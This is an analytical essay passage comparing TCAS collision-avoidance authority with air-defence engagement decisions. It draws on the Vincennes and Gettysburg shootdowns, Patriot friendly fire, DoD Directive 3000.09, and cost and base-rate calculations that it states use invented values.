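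Naval staffs also apply the "unless stopped" principle to people. Under what the Navy calls command by negation, a subordinate commander acts without asking, and the admiral's staff watch and countermand what they disagree with. So even when every missile on a ship is in manual mode, its commander can still act without approval from above unless the staff object.

### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong belief

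On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded data second by second, including what each console operator could see on his read-out. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared these recordings with the crew's testimony.

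Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Intelligence reports had told US crews to expect an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The ship detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles. Within minutes the control room crew believed it was one of the F-14s.

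| | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Type | No identification of type | Iranian F-14 |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which the ship associated with F-14s |
| Height | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A descent of about 1,000 feet per mile towards the ship |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.35 miles from its centre line | Away from its route and moving into an attack position |

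The F-14 label came from a single reading. An operator interrogated the aircraft with a separate IFF unit whose range setting did not follow the target and was still on the airfield. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so the Mode II reply he received probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system never received that reply. But the operator announced an F-14, somebody entered the label in the system, and everyone who looked at the track after that saw it.

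The false descent is harder to explain. Commanders on Vincennes worked from four large screens, which showed position, course and speed but could not show altitude as it changed. Altitude appeared on small read-outs at individual consoles. One operator began to report over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was shouting. His own read-out would have shown a climb. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had a read-out in front of him but passed the report on without checking it. He testified that he had worked with these people and "had no reason to doubt them". The captain didn't normally use his own read-out because he thought his operators could read theirs better.

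A psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined the crew's behaviour for the investigators suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might apply, in which people who are sure of what is happening can reject data that do not fit. The operator was certain that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft ought to be descending.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire, far longer than the 35 seconds or less that a resolution advisory allows. The earlier stages took most of that time. The captain heard of the threat about four minutes before he decided, and his attention was mainly on the boats. The general who reviewed the report estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

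The captain had told his superiors that he meant to fire if the aircraft came within 20 miles, and they agreed, provided he warned it first. The ship broadcast warnings on military and civil emergency frequencies and received no answer. At 20 miles he held his fire, because his equipment had detected none of the radar emissions he would expect from an F-14. He fired about two minutes later, within half a minute of the first report that the aircraft was descending.

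### Whether a better display would have saved the airliner

Two senior officers who endorsed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have decided the outcome. He pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

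Crowe made the same argument about the F-14 label. Without it, the track would have kept its first designation, "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe wrote that the captain could suspect a link with the boats until somebody proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". Under such a rule, an accurate display helps only if it can prove that an aircraft is harmless. Altitude and a Mode III code could not prove this, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed the civil airways.

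The captain's own conduct counts against Crowe's view. He had already delayed because one expected sign of an F-14 was missing. Learning that the aircraft was climbing instead of diving might have delayed him again, and at six miles a minute the airliner would soon have been visible or overhead. But if the aircraft had been hostile, waiting would have greatly reduced the ship's chance to defend itself.

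Experience in the Gulf also made it easier to mistake an airliner for a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, US ships there issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Crews recognised most airliners and so did not challenge them. When an aircraft did not answer a challenge, past experience therefore suggested strongly that it was military, although at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week. The ships' warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for, so an airline pilot who heard one might not have known it was meant for him.

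Crowe concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were accurate. He noted that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify aircraft types, which remained a matter for human judgement. He asked for the large screens to show whether a track was climbing or descending, and for some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. These changes would have improved the status display without turning it into a command display. Nobody disciplined the crew for misreading the old one.

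### USS Gettysburg: missing data and a guess

A US cruiser made a similar mistake more than 36 years later, with much more modern equipment. Early on 22 December 2024 local time, USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and cruise missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. It fired a missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its crew ejected, and the second missed. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

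The ship's displays showed the two jets as "unknown" contacts. The control room believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles, according to the investigation, which The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes. Unlike on Vincennes, the display did not contradict the crew's belief. The "unknown" label was accurate because the ship's systems had not identified the jets, and the crew assumed they were the threat they were expecting.

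Several systems could have identified the jets. The Navy's findings, as reported by Air Force Times, The Aviationist and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, describe trouble with nearly all of them:

| Source of identification | State on the night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults over many weeks, which the operators on duty did not know were still affecting it |
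| Link 16, the data link on which friendly aircraft report their positions | Noticeably degraded, and down for about three hours that evening |
| The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed on the ship |
| The radar aircraft overhead | Radar problems |
| Knowledge of the flight plan | The ship took no part in planning the mission, and some of its crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed |

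The War Zone quotes the investigation as listing the condition of the IFF and Link 16 equipment among the circumstances behind its verdict, and Task & Purpose reports that the investigation found that problems with the ship's equipment contributed to the confusion. The Aviationist's report that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown is therefore hard to accept. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis, and one officer said that the IFF problem affected ships throughout the fleet, not just cruisers.

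The equipment faults explain the missing identification, but the crew still chose to fire. The Washington Times (2025) reports the investigation's finding that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists three contributing causes: too little training with the rest of the carrier group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and planners had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days.

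Eyer's essay gives a more detailed but less certain account, since he relied on unnamed sources and wrote it before the Navy published its findings. He writes that one operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the radar reduction, but when the aircraft reappeared, the crew labelled it as an incoming missile. A second operator identified the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer. A known software fault was holding up this kind of message, IFF replies and Link 16 position reports alike. If this account is right, the automatic block on firing at a friendly aircraft failed because it never received the reply it depended on. The Navy's later statements about faulty IFF software make this plausible but do not confirm the details.

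### Stopping after the first shot

The crew in Gettysburg's control room had several chances to stop. The first sign of trouble on the carrier came when a lawyer on the admiral's staff saw friendly symbols on a track that others had taken for a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the staff officer who could have countermanded the ship, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to The War Zone, people also called for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear them.

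An immediate order might not have saved the first jet, and the second launch came within about a minute. But the third aircraft was still in danger, so those five minutes could have mattered. The Washington Times reports that the second missile deactivated before impact. The jet's crew said the missile's motor burned out and that it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, then exploded in the water. The two accounts are compatible, but neither establishes that anyone aboard Gettysburg stopped the missile.

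The Navy judged the captain of Gettysburg more severely than the Defense Department had judged the captain of Vincennes, and it used a different test. Crowe asked what a prudent officer would have done given what was in the captain's mind. The Gettysburg investigators measured the decision against "the totality of information available" to the captain and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", though they accepted that his team had been unable to help him regain situational awareness. Their test holds a captain responsible for accurate data on a screen nobody read, which Crowe's does not, and also for knowing the condition of his ship's equipment.

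### Patriot in 2003, and a more recent case

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of which the computer had presented as missiles. In March a battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew, after its computer classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. A British board of inquiry found that the operators who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, likewise found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement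 and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

Friendly fire inquiries often take a long time to settle even basic facts. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses a shootdown that the US and Kuwaiti governments had acknowledged as friendly fire but not explained, because an investigation was pending. Most observers blamed a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot battery, but anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired. Because even the weapon was in dispute, the incident was weak evidence about automation, despite the article's title.

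### The US rule on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets US policy on how much of this sequence a machine may carry out. The current version dates from January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

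The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, after which the weapon carries out the engagement | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can intervene and end the engagement | Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon, with no operator placed to intervene | A munition that searches an area and attacks what it finds |

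Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from this review. The main exemption covers local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, which leave too little time for a person to approve each shot or involve too many targets at once. The weapon must protect either a staffed installation or the crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries it. The 2023 version added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

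These exemptions remove one layer of approval but not the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement. They apply only to materiel targets, so a defensive gun may select an incoming missile but not individual people. This limit gives an airliner little protection, because a system that misidentifies it as a missile or a bomber will still treat it as materiel.

The two naval shootdowns also fall on the less restricted side of the directive's definitions. In both, officers chose the target and ordered the launch, so the weapons were semi-autonomous as the ships used them. The senior review would not have applied, because it concerns weapons that select their own targets. But the directive also requires semi-autonomous weapons to have an operator interface that is readily understandable and gives clear feedback on the state of the system. This requirement bears more directly on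 Gettysburg, because an IFF system that fails without its operators knowing does not meet it. Operators with no warning of the fault have no reason to treat an unanswered challenge as anything but suspicious.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts in Geneva has a mandate to settle the elements of a possible agreement by consensus and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group's working drafts have called for human judgement and control suited to the context in which a weapon operates. They have also separated weapons that states should ban, because nobody could use them lawfully, from weapons that states should regulate.

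The choice between "judgement" and "control" matters in air defence. The United States has preferred "judgement", which a commander can exercise in advance by choosing where to put a weapon, which mode to use and what criteria to load. Many other governments and campaigners want meaningful human control, which suggests that a person can still affect the particular attack. A ship's captain who turns Phalanx to automatic as missiles approach has clearly exercised judgement, but he may not control each burst, because the gun may finish firing before he could assess the target.

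The limits that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 could allow such weapons. The committee would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the duration and area of use, keeping a human supervisor who can intervene in time, and using them only where no civilians are present. A gun that defends a warship in the open ocean could meet all these conditions. The last condition would have been hard to meet in the Persian Gulf in 1988, because 18 civil air routes covered at least half of its navigable waters.

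## The argument from TCAS to air defence, premise by premise

After the Überlingen collision, aviation put the RA above the controller's instruction. Someone who wanted armed forces to treat engagement recommendations the same way could argue from six premises:

1. When the command appears, the person has no time to deliberate.
2. In that time, the machine has better information than the person.
3. Obeying a mistaken command costs little compared with ignoring a correct one.
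4. The other side carries the same kind of system and cooperates.
5. Testing and service have established how often the commands are wrong.
6. A firm rule, learned in advance, makes people obey.

It would follow that an air-defence crew, like a flight crew, should carry out the machine's command unless a narrow safety exception applies. In its strongest form, the argument is only that the machine will sometimes pick out the wrong aircraft, but crews left to choose will do so more often. The shootdowns by Vincennes and Gettysburg give that claim some support, since officers decided to fire in both.

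The premises do not all need to hold equally well. For example, if the machine were almost never wrong, the consequences of a mistaken command would matter much less.

### Writers who favour machine authority

Armed forces do not appear to have cited TCAS as a model for air defence, and writers on TCAS have mostly discussed only aviation. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (2022) describes the introduction of TCAS as a shift of authority "from humans to machines", but it is about aircraft and air traffic. CASTAC's *Why Should I Obey a Machine?* (2013), an anthropology blog essay prompted by the Überlingen collision, is also about civil flying.

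Inagaki's *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (2005) comes closest to making this argument. He points out that TCAS has no authority to make pilots follow an RA, and cites Überlingen as a case in which professionals responded wrongly. He contrasts TCAS with the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on combat aircraft, which does take control. But he applies the lesson to cars, not weapons.

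Inagaki uses a scale of automation that runs from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the computer ignores the person. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. The scale has no level at which the person is obliged to approve. TCAS under the priority rule is such a case, because the pilot flies the manoeuvre but the rule has already settled most of the decision.

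Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, put the case for machine authority into probabilities. They compare a car that warns its driver to brake with a car that brakes by itself. If the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver has not reacted, a warning prevents the accident with probability

P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

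Automatic braking removes the last factor. With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.70, the warning works 65 per cent of the time and automatic braking 93 per cent. Both systems react equally often to dangers that do not exist, but a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan accept this and conclude that a machine may sometimes have to take over without being asked. Their formula covers only prevented accidents, so the harm from false interventions has to be judged separately, which is fairly easy for braking but much harder for missiles.

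In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), Montgomery, a US Navy commander writing at the Naval War College, makes the case for automation in weapons. She argues that Pentagon policy rests on outdated assumptions about how much time people will have, and on an unexamined trust that human judgement is better than a machine's. She imagines a destroyer near a disputed reef in the South China Sea, with its Aegis system set to require an operator's permission. Supersonic missiles hit the ship less than five seconds after the alarm. She thinks people will trust such systems only if they can predict what the machines will do and trace how they reached a decision.

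### Seconds for missiles, minutes for aircraft

The premise about time holds for every RA, since each second a pilot spends thinking costs vertical spacing.

The time available in air defence depends on the target. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers 20 nautical miles in about 36 seconds, while an aircraft at 360 knots takes 200 seconds. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, notes that even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act. She gives this as the reason defences against incoming rockets have authority to launch.

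The targets that leave the least time to respond are often the easiest to identify. No airliner flies at three times the speed of sound, so a correct speed measurement is enough to rule one out. Slower cruise missiles and drones look more like aircraft, but they leave more time. The exception is when the computer misidentifies the target. A Patriot system showed its crew a British Tornado as an incoming missile, and that error created the urgency that seemed to justify a quick response.

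The captain of Vincennes had minutes to decide, but he was also fighting a gun battle and his crew gave him bad reports. One remedy would be a binding command. Another would be to get him accurate information sooner. The priority rule cannot do this for pilots, because an RA comes only after earlier chances to separate the aircraft have failed.

### Positions and intentions

TCAS predicts where two aircraft will be in half a minute. It cannot observe such things as storms, terrain and the controller's instructions, which Kuchar and Drumm give as a major reason why regulators certified it only to advise. The priority rule still works because these missing facts seldom change which way the aircraft should go. When they do, as with high ground, the rule's exceptions apply.

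An air-defence system also measures positions well, but the crew need to know what the aircraft is and what its pilot intends, and radar measures neither. Cummings distinguishes automated systems, which apply fixed rules to unambiguous data, from autonomous ones, which must interpret uncertain data. By this test TCAS is automated, and so is a gun that fires at anything fast, low and heading for the ship, as long as nothing harmless ever fits that description.

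She uses a 1994 shootdown over northern Iraq to show how badly people cope with uncertain targets. Two US F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a US radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters into the area, but the controller talking to the F-15s from the same aircraft did not know. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

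A computer with only the fighters' sensor data would have lacked the same fact. If it had combined the information from both controllers, it could have had a better picture than anyone involved. The premise can therefore hold for friendly aircraft when the data links work and somebody has entered the flight plans. It holds less well for an unfamiliar aircraft, because the computer and the crew may both lack decisive information about it.

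Cummings concludes that, for now, people must identify uncertain, moving targets because computer vision is too unreliable. She adds that if a machine ever proved better than people at this, armed forces would be obliged to use it. Her judgement dates from 2019 and concerns learned image recognition, so it is weaker evidence about a radar system that applies fixed rules to speed and height.

### What a wrong command costs

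Let p be the chance that a command is correct, W the cost of obeying it when it is wrong, and M the cost of ignoring it when it is right. The expected cost of obeying is (1 − p) × W, and the expected cost of ignoring it is p × M. Obeying is better when

p > W ÷ (W + M)

Suppose an RA requires a 500-foot climb, and that an unnecessary climb does 1 unit of harm, through fuel use and disturbance, while a collision does 100,000. These values are invented. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 100,001, or about 0.001 per cent. The European estimate given earlier, one collision avoided for roughly 3,800 RAs, corresponds to 0.026 per cent, 26 times the threshold. Pilots should therefore obey even though almost every RA will turn out to be unnecessary.

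This calculation must also allow for RAs that cause a collision. If one unnecessary RA in 100,000 did so, the average harm from obeying would rise by 1 unit and the threshold would double, but it would still be far below 0.026 per cent. Kuchar and Drumm write that TCAS "does not necessarily need to operate perfectly to be effective", and with these values obeying would stop being worthwhile only if TCAS caused nearly as many collisions as it prevented.

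For a missile launch, again using invented numbers, suppose that a wrong shot destroys an airliner with 150 people on board. Suppose also that failing to shoot at a real attacker leads to 50 deaths on average, since some attackers miss and the ship has other defences. The crew should then obey a command to fire only if the chance that it is correct exceeds 150 ÷ (150 + 50), or 75 per cent.

The threshold depends on the situation. If the only harmless aircraft nearby are friendly fighters with a crew of two, a wrong shot kills 2 people and the threshold falls to about 4 per cent. If a civilian death weighs twice as much as a sailor's, because the sailor accepted the risk and the passenger did not, the threshold for the airliner rises to 86 per cent. Montgomery also mentions the danger that China might mistake an accidental launch in disputed waters for an attack. But for a battery protecting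 a city, M could be thousands of lives, and the threshold would be very low.

The formula also leaves out a third choice, waiting. A pilot who waits during an RA loses spacing, but an air-defence crew that waits may get a radio reply or a clearer view of the aircraft's course. If waiting a minute adds little risk, the crew should wait even when the command's chance of being correct is above the threshold.

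### How common hostile aircraft are

The chance that a command is correct depends on the proportion of tracks that are hostile as well as on the accuracy of the system. Suppose a classifier labels 99 per cent of hostile tracks as hostile and 99 per cent of harmless tracks as harmless. If 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, then 100,000 tracks include 100 hostile ones, and the classifier labels 99 of them correctly. But it also labels 999 of the 99,900 harmless tracks as hostile, so only about 9 per cent of its 1,098 "hostile" labels are correct.

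| Share of tracks that are hostile | Chance that "fire" is correct | Chance that "do not fire" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 34 | 75% | 99.97% |
| Half | 99% | 99% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.99% | 50% |

With the invented values for an airliner, a command to fire is worth obeying only when more than about 1 track in 34 is hostile. A commander who made "fire" binding would therefore need to estimate that share and revise it as the situation changed. If only 1 track in 1,000 were hostile, the classifier would have to mislabel no more than about 1 harmless track in 3,000, instead of 1 in 100, for 75 per cent of its "fire" commands to be aimed at hostile tracks.

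An engineer could reply that the machine should do this calculation itself, as ACAS X already does when it weighs probabilities against costs. A well-designed weapon system would recommend firing only when the chance was above the threshold, so the crew would have no reason to repeat the calculation.

This is a good reply if the estimate of how many tracks are hostile is sound. The designers of ACAS X could base their estimates on large numbers of recorded flights. But the share of hostile aircraft near a ship can change within an hour, and the estimate has to come from intelligence, which can be wrong. The crew of the Vincennes had warnings of an attack around a particular date, and those warnings would have raised the machine's estimate as they raised the crew's.

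The answer also depends on which tracks the estimate counts. For example, the record of challenges by US ships in the Gulf left out most airliners, because crews recognised them and did not need to challenge them. A computer that used that record as its base rate would have made the same mistake as the crew.

### An opponent who does not cooperate

TCAS depends on replies from other aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Technologies that separate crewed and uncrewed aircraft* describes early collision-avoidance equipment as relying on aircraft to broadcast accurate information about themselves. Airliners do so because every crew wants to avoid a collision, and coordination depends on that shared interest.

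Attackers have the opposite interest, and can switch off their transponders, jam the radar, fly along an airway or imitate a civil reply. Once they learn which features trigger a command to fire, they can avoid showing them. TCAS has to cope with mistakes and, very rarely, interference, but nobody normally flies in a way designed to make it fail.

Airliners fall in between. They reply to interrogation and keep to published routes, but their pilots do not receive the missile battery's commands and may not realise that a warning is for them. Friendly aircraft come closest to the TCAS case, because encrypted replies and data links let the aircraft and the battery exchange identities when the equipment works.

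Air defence has a counterpart to TCAS coordination. When several ships or batteries divide incoming missiles between them, each relies on the others to engage their share. A crew who refuse to fire at their assigned target may leave a missile that nobody else is covering, just as a crew who ignore an RA can take away the other aircraft's protection. This gives some support to binding commands in a raid, but none in an encounter between one ship and one unidentified aircraft.

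### Error rates in peace and war

Engineers have good estimates of how well TCAS works, from simulations and from monitoring in several countries. Simulations cited in the 2025 review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* found that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 even when only one of the two aircraft carries it.

Even so, the fault in the reversal logic became a priority only after the deaths at Überlingen. According to Kuchar and Drumm, EUROCONTROL then estimated from monitoring that the problem arose more than fifty times a year in Europe and might cause a collision there every four years. Such an estimate is possible only because airliners fly millions of similar hours.

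A navy could collect some of the same evidence. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its highest plausible error rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. To show that a classifier mislabels fewer than 1 harmless aircraft in 3,000, testers would need about 9,000 harmless tracks with no mistakes. In 1988, traffic through Oman's control centre would have supplied that many tracks in about five weeks.

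But those tracks would describe peacetime. In war, identification equipment fails, airliners change their routes and friendly aircraft return damaged or unannounced. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* (2024) argues that systems tested in peace may not be robust enough for war, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who calls AI "an economic product of peace". The same objection applies to older systems without AI. Testers also have very few recordings of real attacks, so they know even less about how often a system would miss one.

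Errors in air defence may also occur in groups. A wrong RA normally affects one encounter, but a fault in a ship's identification equipment can affect every friendly aircraft the ship tracks and, if the fault is in the software, every ship that runs it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre examines how much damage a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could do before people regained control of it. An average error rate does not describe that risk well.

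Writers who share these doubts disagree about the remedy. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues for meaningful human control of military AI. Cummings finds "meaningful human control" too vague, since it could mean anything from pressing the launch button to watching the missile until impact. She would instead require certification, with tests showing that an autonomous weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end US weapon manufacturers' protection from liability. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, calls for certification too, so that the military and Congress can see where a system is likely to fail before a contract is awarded.

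Certification would bring air defence closer to aviation's position. It would still have to specify the conditions in which the certified error rate holds, and crews would need to know when those conditions no longer applied.

### What a rule can make people do

The priority rule ended the uncertainty about whom to obey, but crews in the European radar recordings still followed only a little over half of RAs. Trust also matters. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) cites a simulator study in which crews who thought TCAS was malfunctioning were likely to switch it to traffic advisories only or to standby.

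In air defence, people may obey too readily. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis. It finds that the Army's training and procedures favoured the system's output, while the Navy's favoured the human operator. Both habits have led to harm, the first when Patriot crews followed incorrect directions and the second when people distrusted automation that was working. The comparison suggests that training can make crews obey a machine, perhaps more reliably than a rule alone has made pilots obey one, but training cannot make crews obey only when the machine is right.

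John Hawley doubts that crews can remain a useful check on such a system. He worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the friendly-fire incidents of 2003. Hawley (2017) warns against assuming that better technology has made the old lessons obsolete, including the lesson that the tasks automation leaves to people are hard to prepare for and perform. An operator who accepts correct recommendations for months gets little practice at recognising a wrong one.

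Inagaki reports an experiment that shows how quickly this can happen. Twenty students drove a simulated car whose cruise control could brake only gently, so they had to brake hard themselves when the vehicle ahead slowed sharply. An alert told them when to brake for seven trials. On the next trial no alert came, and they reacted significantly later. Students in a simulator differ greatly from a missile crew, but seven trials is also far less exposure than months on watch.

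Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts raise the same problem for air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Their cases include the Vincennes shootdown, friendly fire by Patriot batteries, and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. A rule requiring operators to obey the display would strengthen their concern, because operators would remain formally responsible for the shot but lose most of their control over it.

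### Four hard cases

The case for a binding command, or for an automatic mode, is strongest in a saturation raid, when dozens of missiles and drones approach at once. Time is short, most tracks are hostile, and each battery relies on the others. If half the tracks are hostile and the only harmless aircraft are friendly fighters, a command to fire is correct 99 per cent of the time, compared with a threshold of 4 per cent.

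The share of hostile tracks can still vary greatly within a raid. Tracks approaching from the enemy coast may nearly all be missiles, while those coming down the carrier's recovery route are probably its own jets. A single rule for the whole sky would treat both alike. Schraagen notes that close-in guns also destroy friendly targets that match their preset criteria, so the most important decision may be which areas and speeds the crew excludes before the raid begins.

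A lone unidentified aircraft near an airway is the opposite case. If 1 such track in 1,000 is hostile, a command to fire from the 99 per cent classifier is correct 9 per cent of the time, well below the 75 per cent threshold. A crew who always obeyed would destroy about ten harmless aircraft for every attacker. The crew would usually have minutes to find out more, and a display of the aircraft's height, route and replies would help them more than a command.

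TCAS sometimes withholds an RA when its estimate of the other aircraft's path is too uncertain. An air-defence computer should likewise be able to withhold a recommendation, and the crew should not take "unknown" to mean "hostile", as Gettysburg's crew apparently did.

Suppose the system displays "do not fire" because the target has returned a valid encrypted reply, and the captain orders the operator to fire. Like the Tupolev pilots, the operator has conflicting orders from a person in authority and a machine. Under the aviation rule, the operator would follow the machine, and the probabilities also support holding fire. If half of all tracks are hostile, the odds after a "do not fire" are 99 to 1 that the aircraft is harmless. To reach the 75 per cent threshold for firing, the captain would need other evidence that was about 300 times as likely to appear if the aircraft was hostile as if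 it was harmless.

Such evidence can exist, for example if the aircraft has just released a weapon or intelligence shows that the enemy has captured a transponder. A rule could let the captain override the hold on such evidence if a second officer agrees. A suspicion that the aircraft is behaving oddly would not be enough. The operator needs to know the rule in advance, because nobody can work it out during the engagement.

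When two TCAS units disagree, the one with the higher address gives way. This works because it can be safe for either aircraft to climb as long as the other descends. Two air-defence systems that disagree about an aircraft's identity cannot both be right, so an arbitrary tie-break would often choose the wrong answer.

If two systems are each 99 per cent accurate, their errors are independent, and they give opposite labels, the labels cancel out and the chance that the aircraft is hostile returns to the base rate. Near an airway that rate is low, so the crew should hold fire. In a raid where half the tracks are hostile, the chance is 50 per cent, which is too low to justify the risk to an airliner but high enough if only fighters are nearby. If both systems use the same faulty data link, their errors are not independent, and the crew should give more weight to whichever system has a separate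 source of information.

### Binding orders not to fire

The TCAS precedent supports binding commands to hold fire more strongly than binding commands to fire. With the invented values for an airliner, wrongly holding fire loses 50 lives and wrongly firing loses 150, so the threshold for obeying "do not fire" is 25 per cent. The command exceeds this threshold in every row of the table above, even the one in which 99 tracks in 100 are hostile. If no airliner could be present and only fighters are at risk, the threshold rises to 96 per cent, and in a heavy raid the command would fall short of it.

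A command to hold fire can follow from a valid encrypted reply, which is positive evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A recommendation to fire often depends on the absence of a reply, which has many innocent explanations. A crew who wrongly hold fire can sometimes still shoot a few seconds later, but they may have no way to stop a missile fired by mistake.

Aviation's nearest equivalent to a hold is the ban on manoeuvring opposite to an RA, which has a stronger justification than the duty to follow every RA exactly. The hold and the ban both prohibit the most dangerous action but leave some freedom to choose among the others. A hold is also easier to obey because the crew comply by doing nothing, much as pilots follow "level off" RAs more readily than RAs to climb or descend.

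But a crew convinced that they are under attack will not find it easy. Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which people readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to. They were less willing to accept one that blocked a lane change they wanted to make, although the simulated computer never made a mistake. One solution Inagaki and Sheridan discuss is to stiffen the steering wheel, so that the driver can still turn it with more force. The captain's override, which needs a second officer's agreement, would work in the same way but would take a few seconds.

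An enemy could also exploit a binding hold by imitating the signs that trigger it. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes and airways in 1988, and if those signs had forced a ship to hold its fire, any attacker could have used them for protection. A hold that the crew cannot easily override is safe only if it rests on evidence that is hard to forge, such as an encrypted reply. Airliners do not carry the equipment to send one, so the strongest form of the rule would protect friendly aircraft much better than civilian ones.

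Crews who are used to seeing "do not fire" on friendly aircraft may also come to read its absence as permission to shoot, much as the drivers braked late when an expected alert did not come. The stuck messages reported aboard Gettysburg would have caused such an absence. A hold command therefore needs a continuous display of whether the identification equipment is working, so that the crew can tell when a warning may be missing because of a fault.
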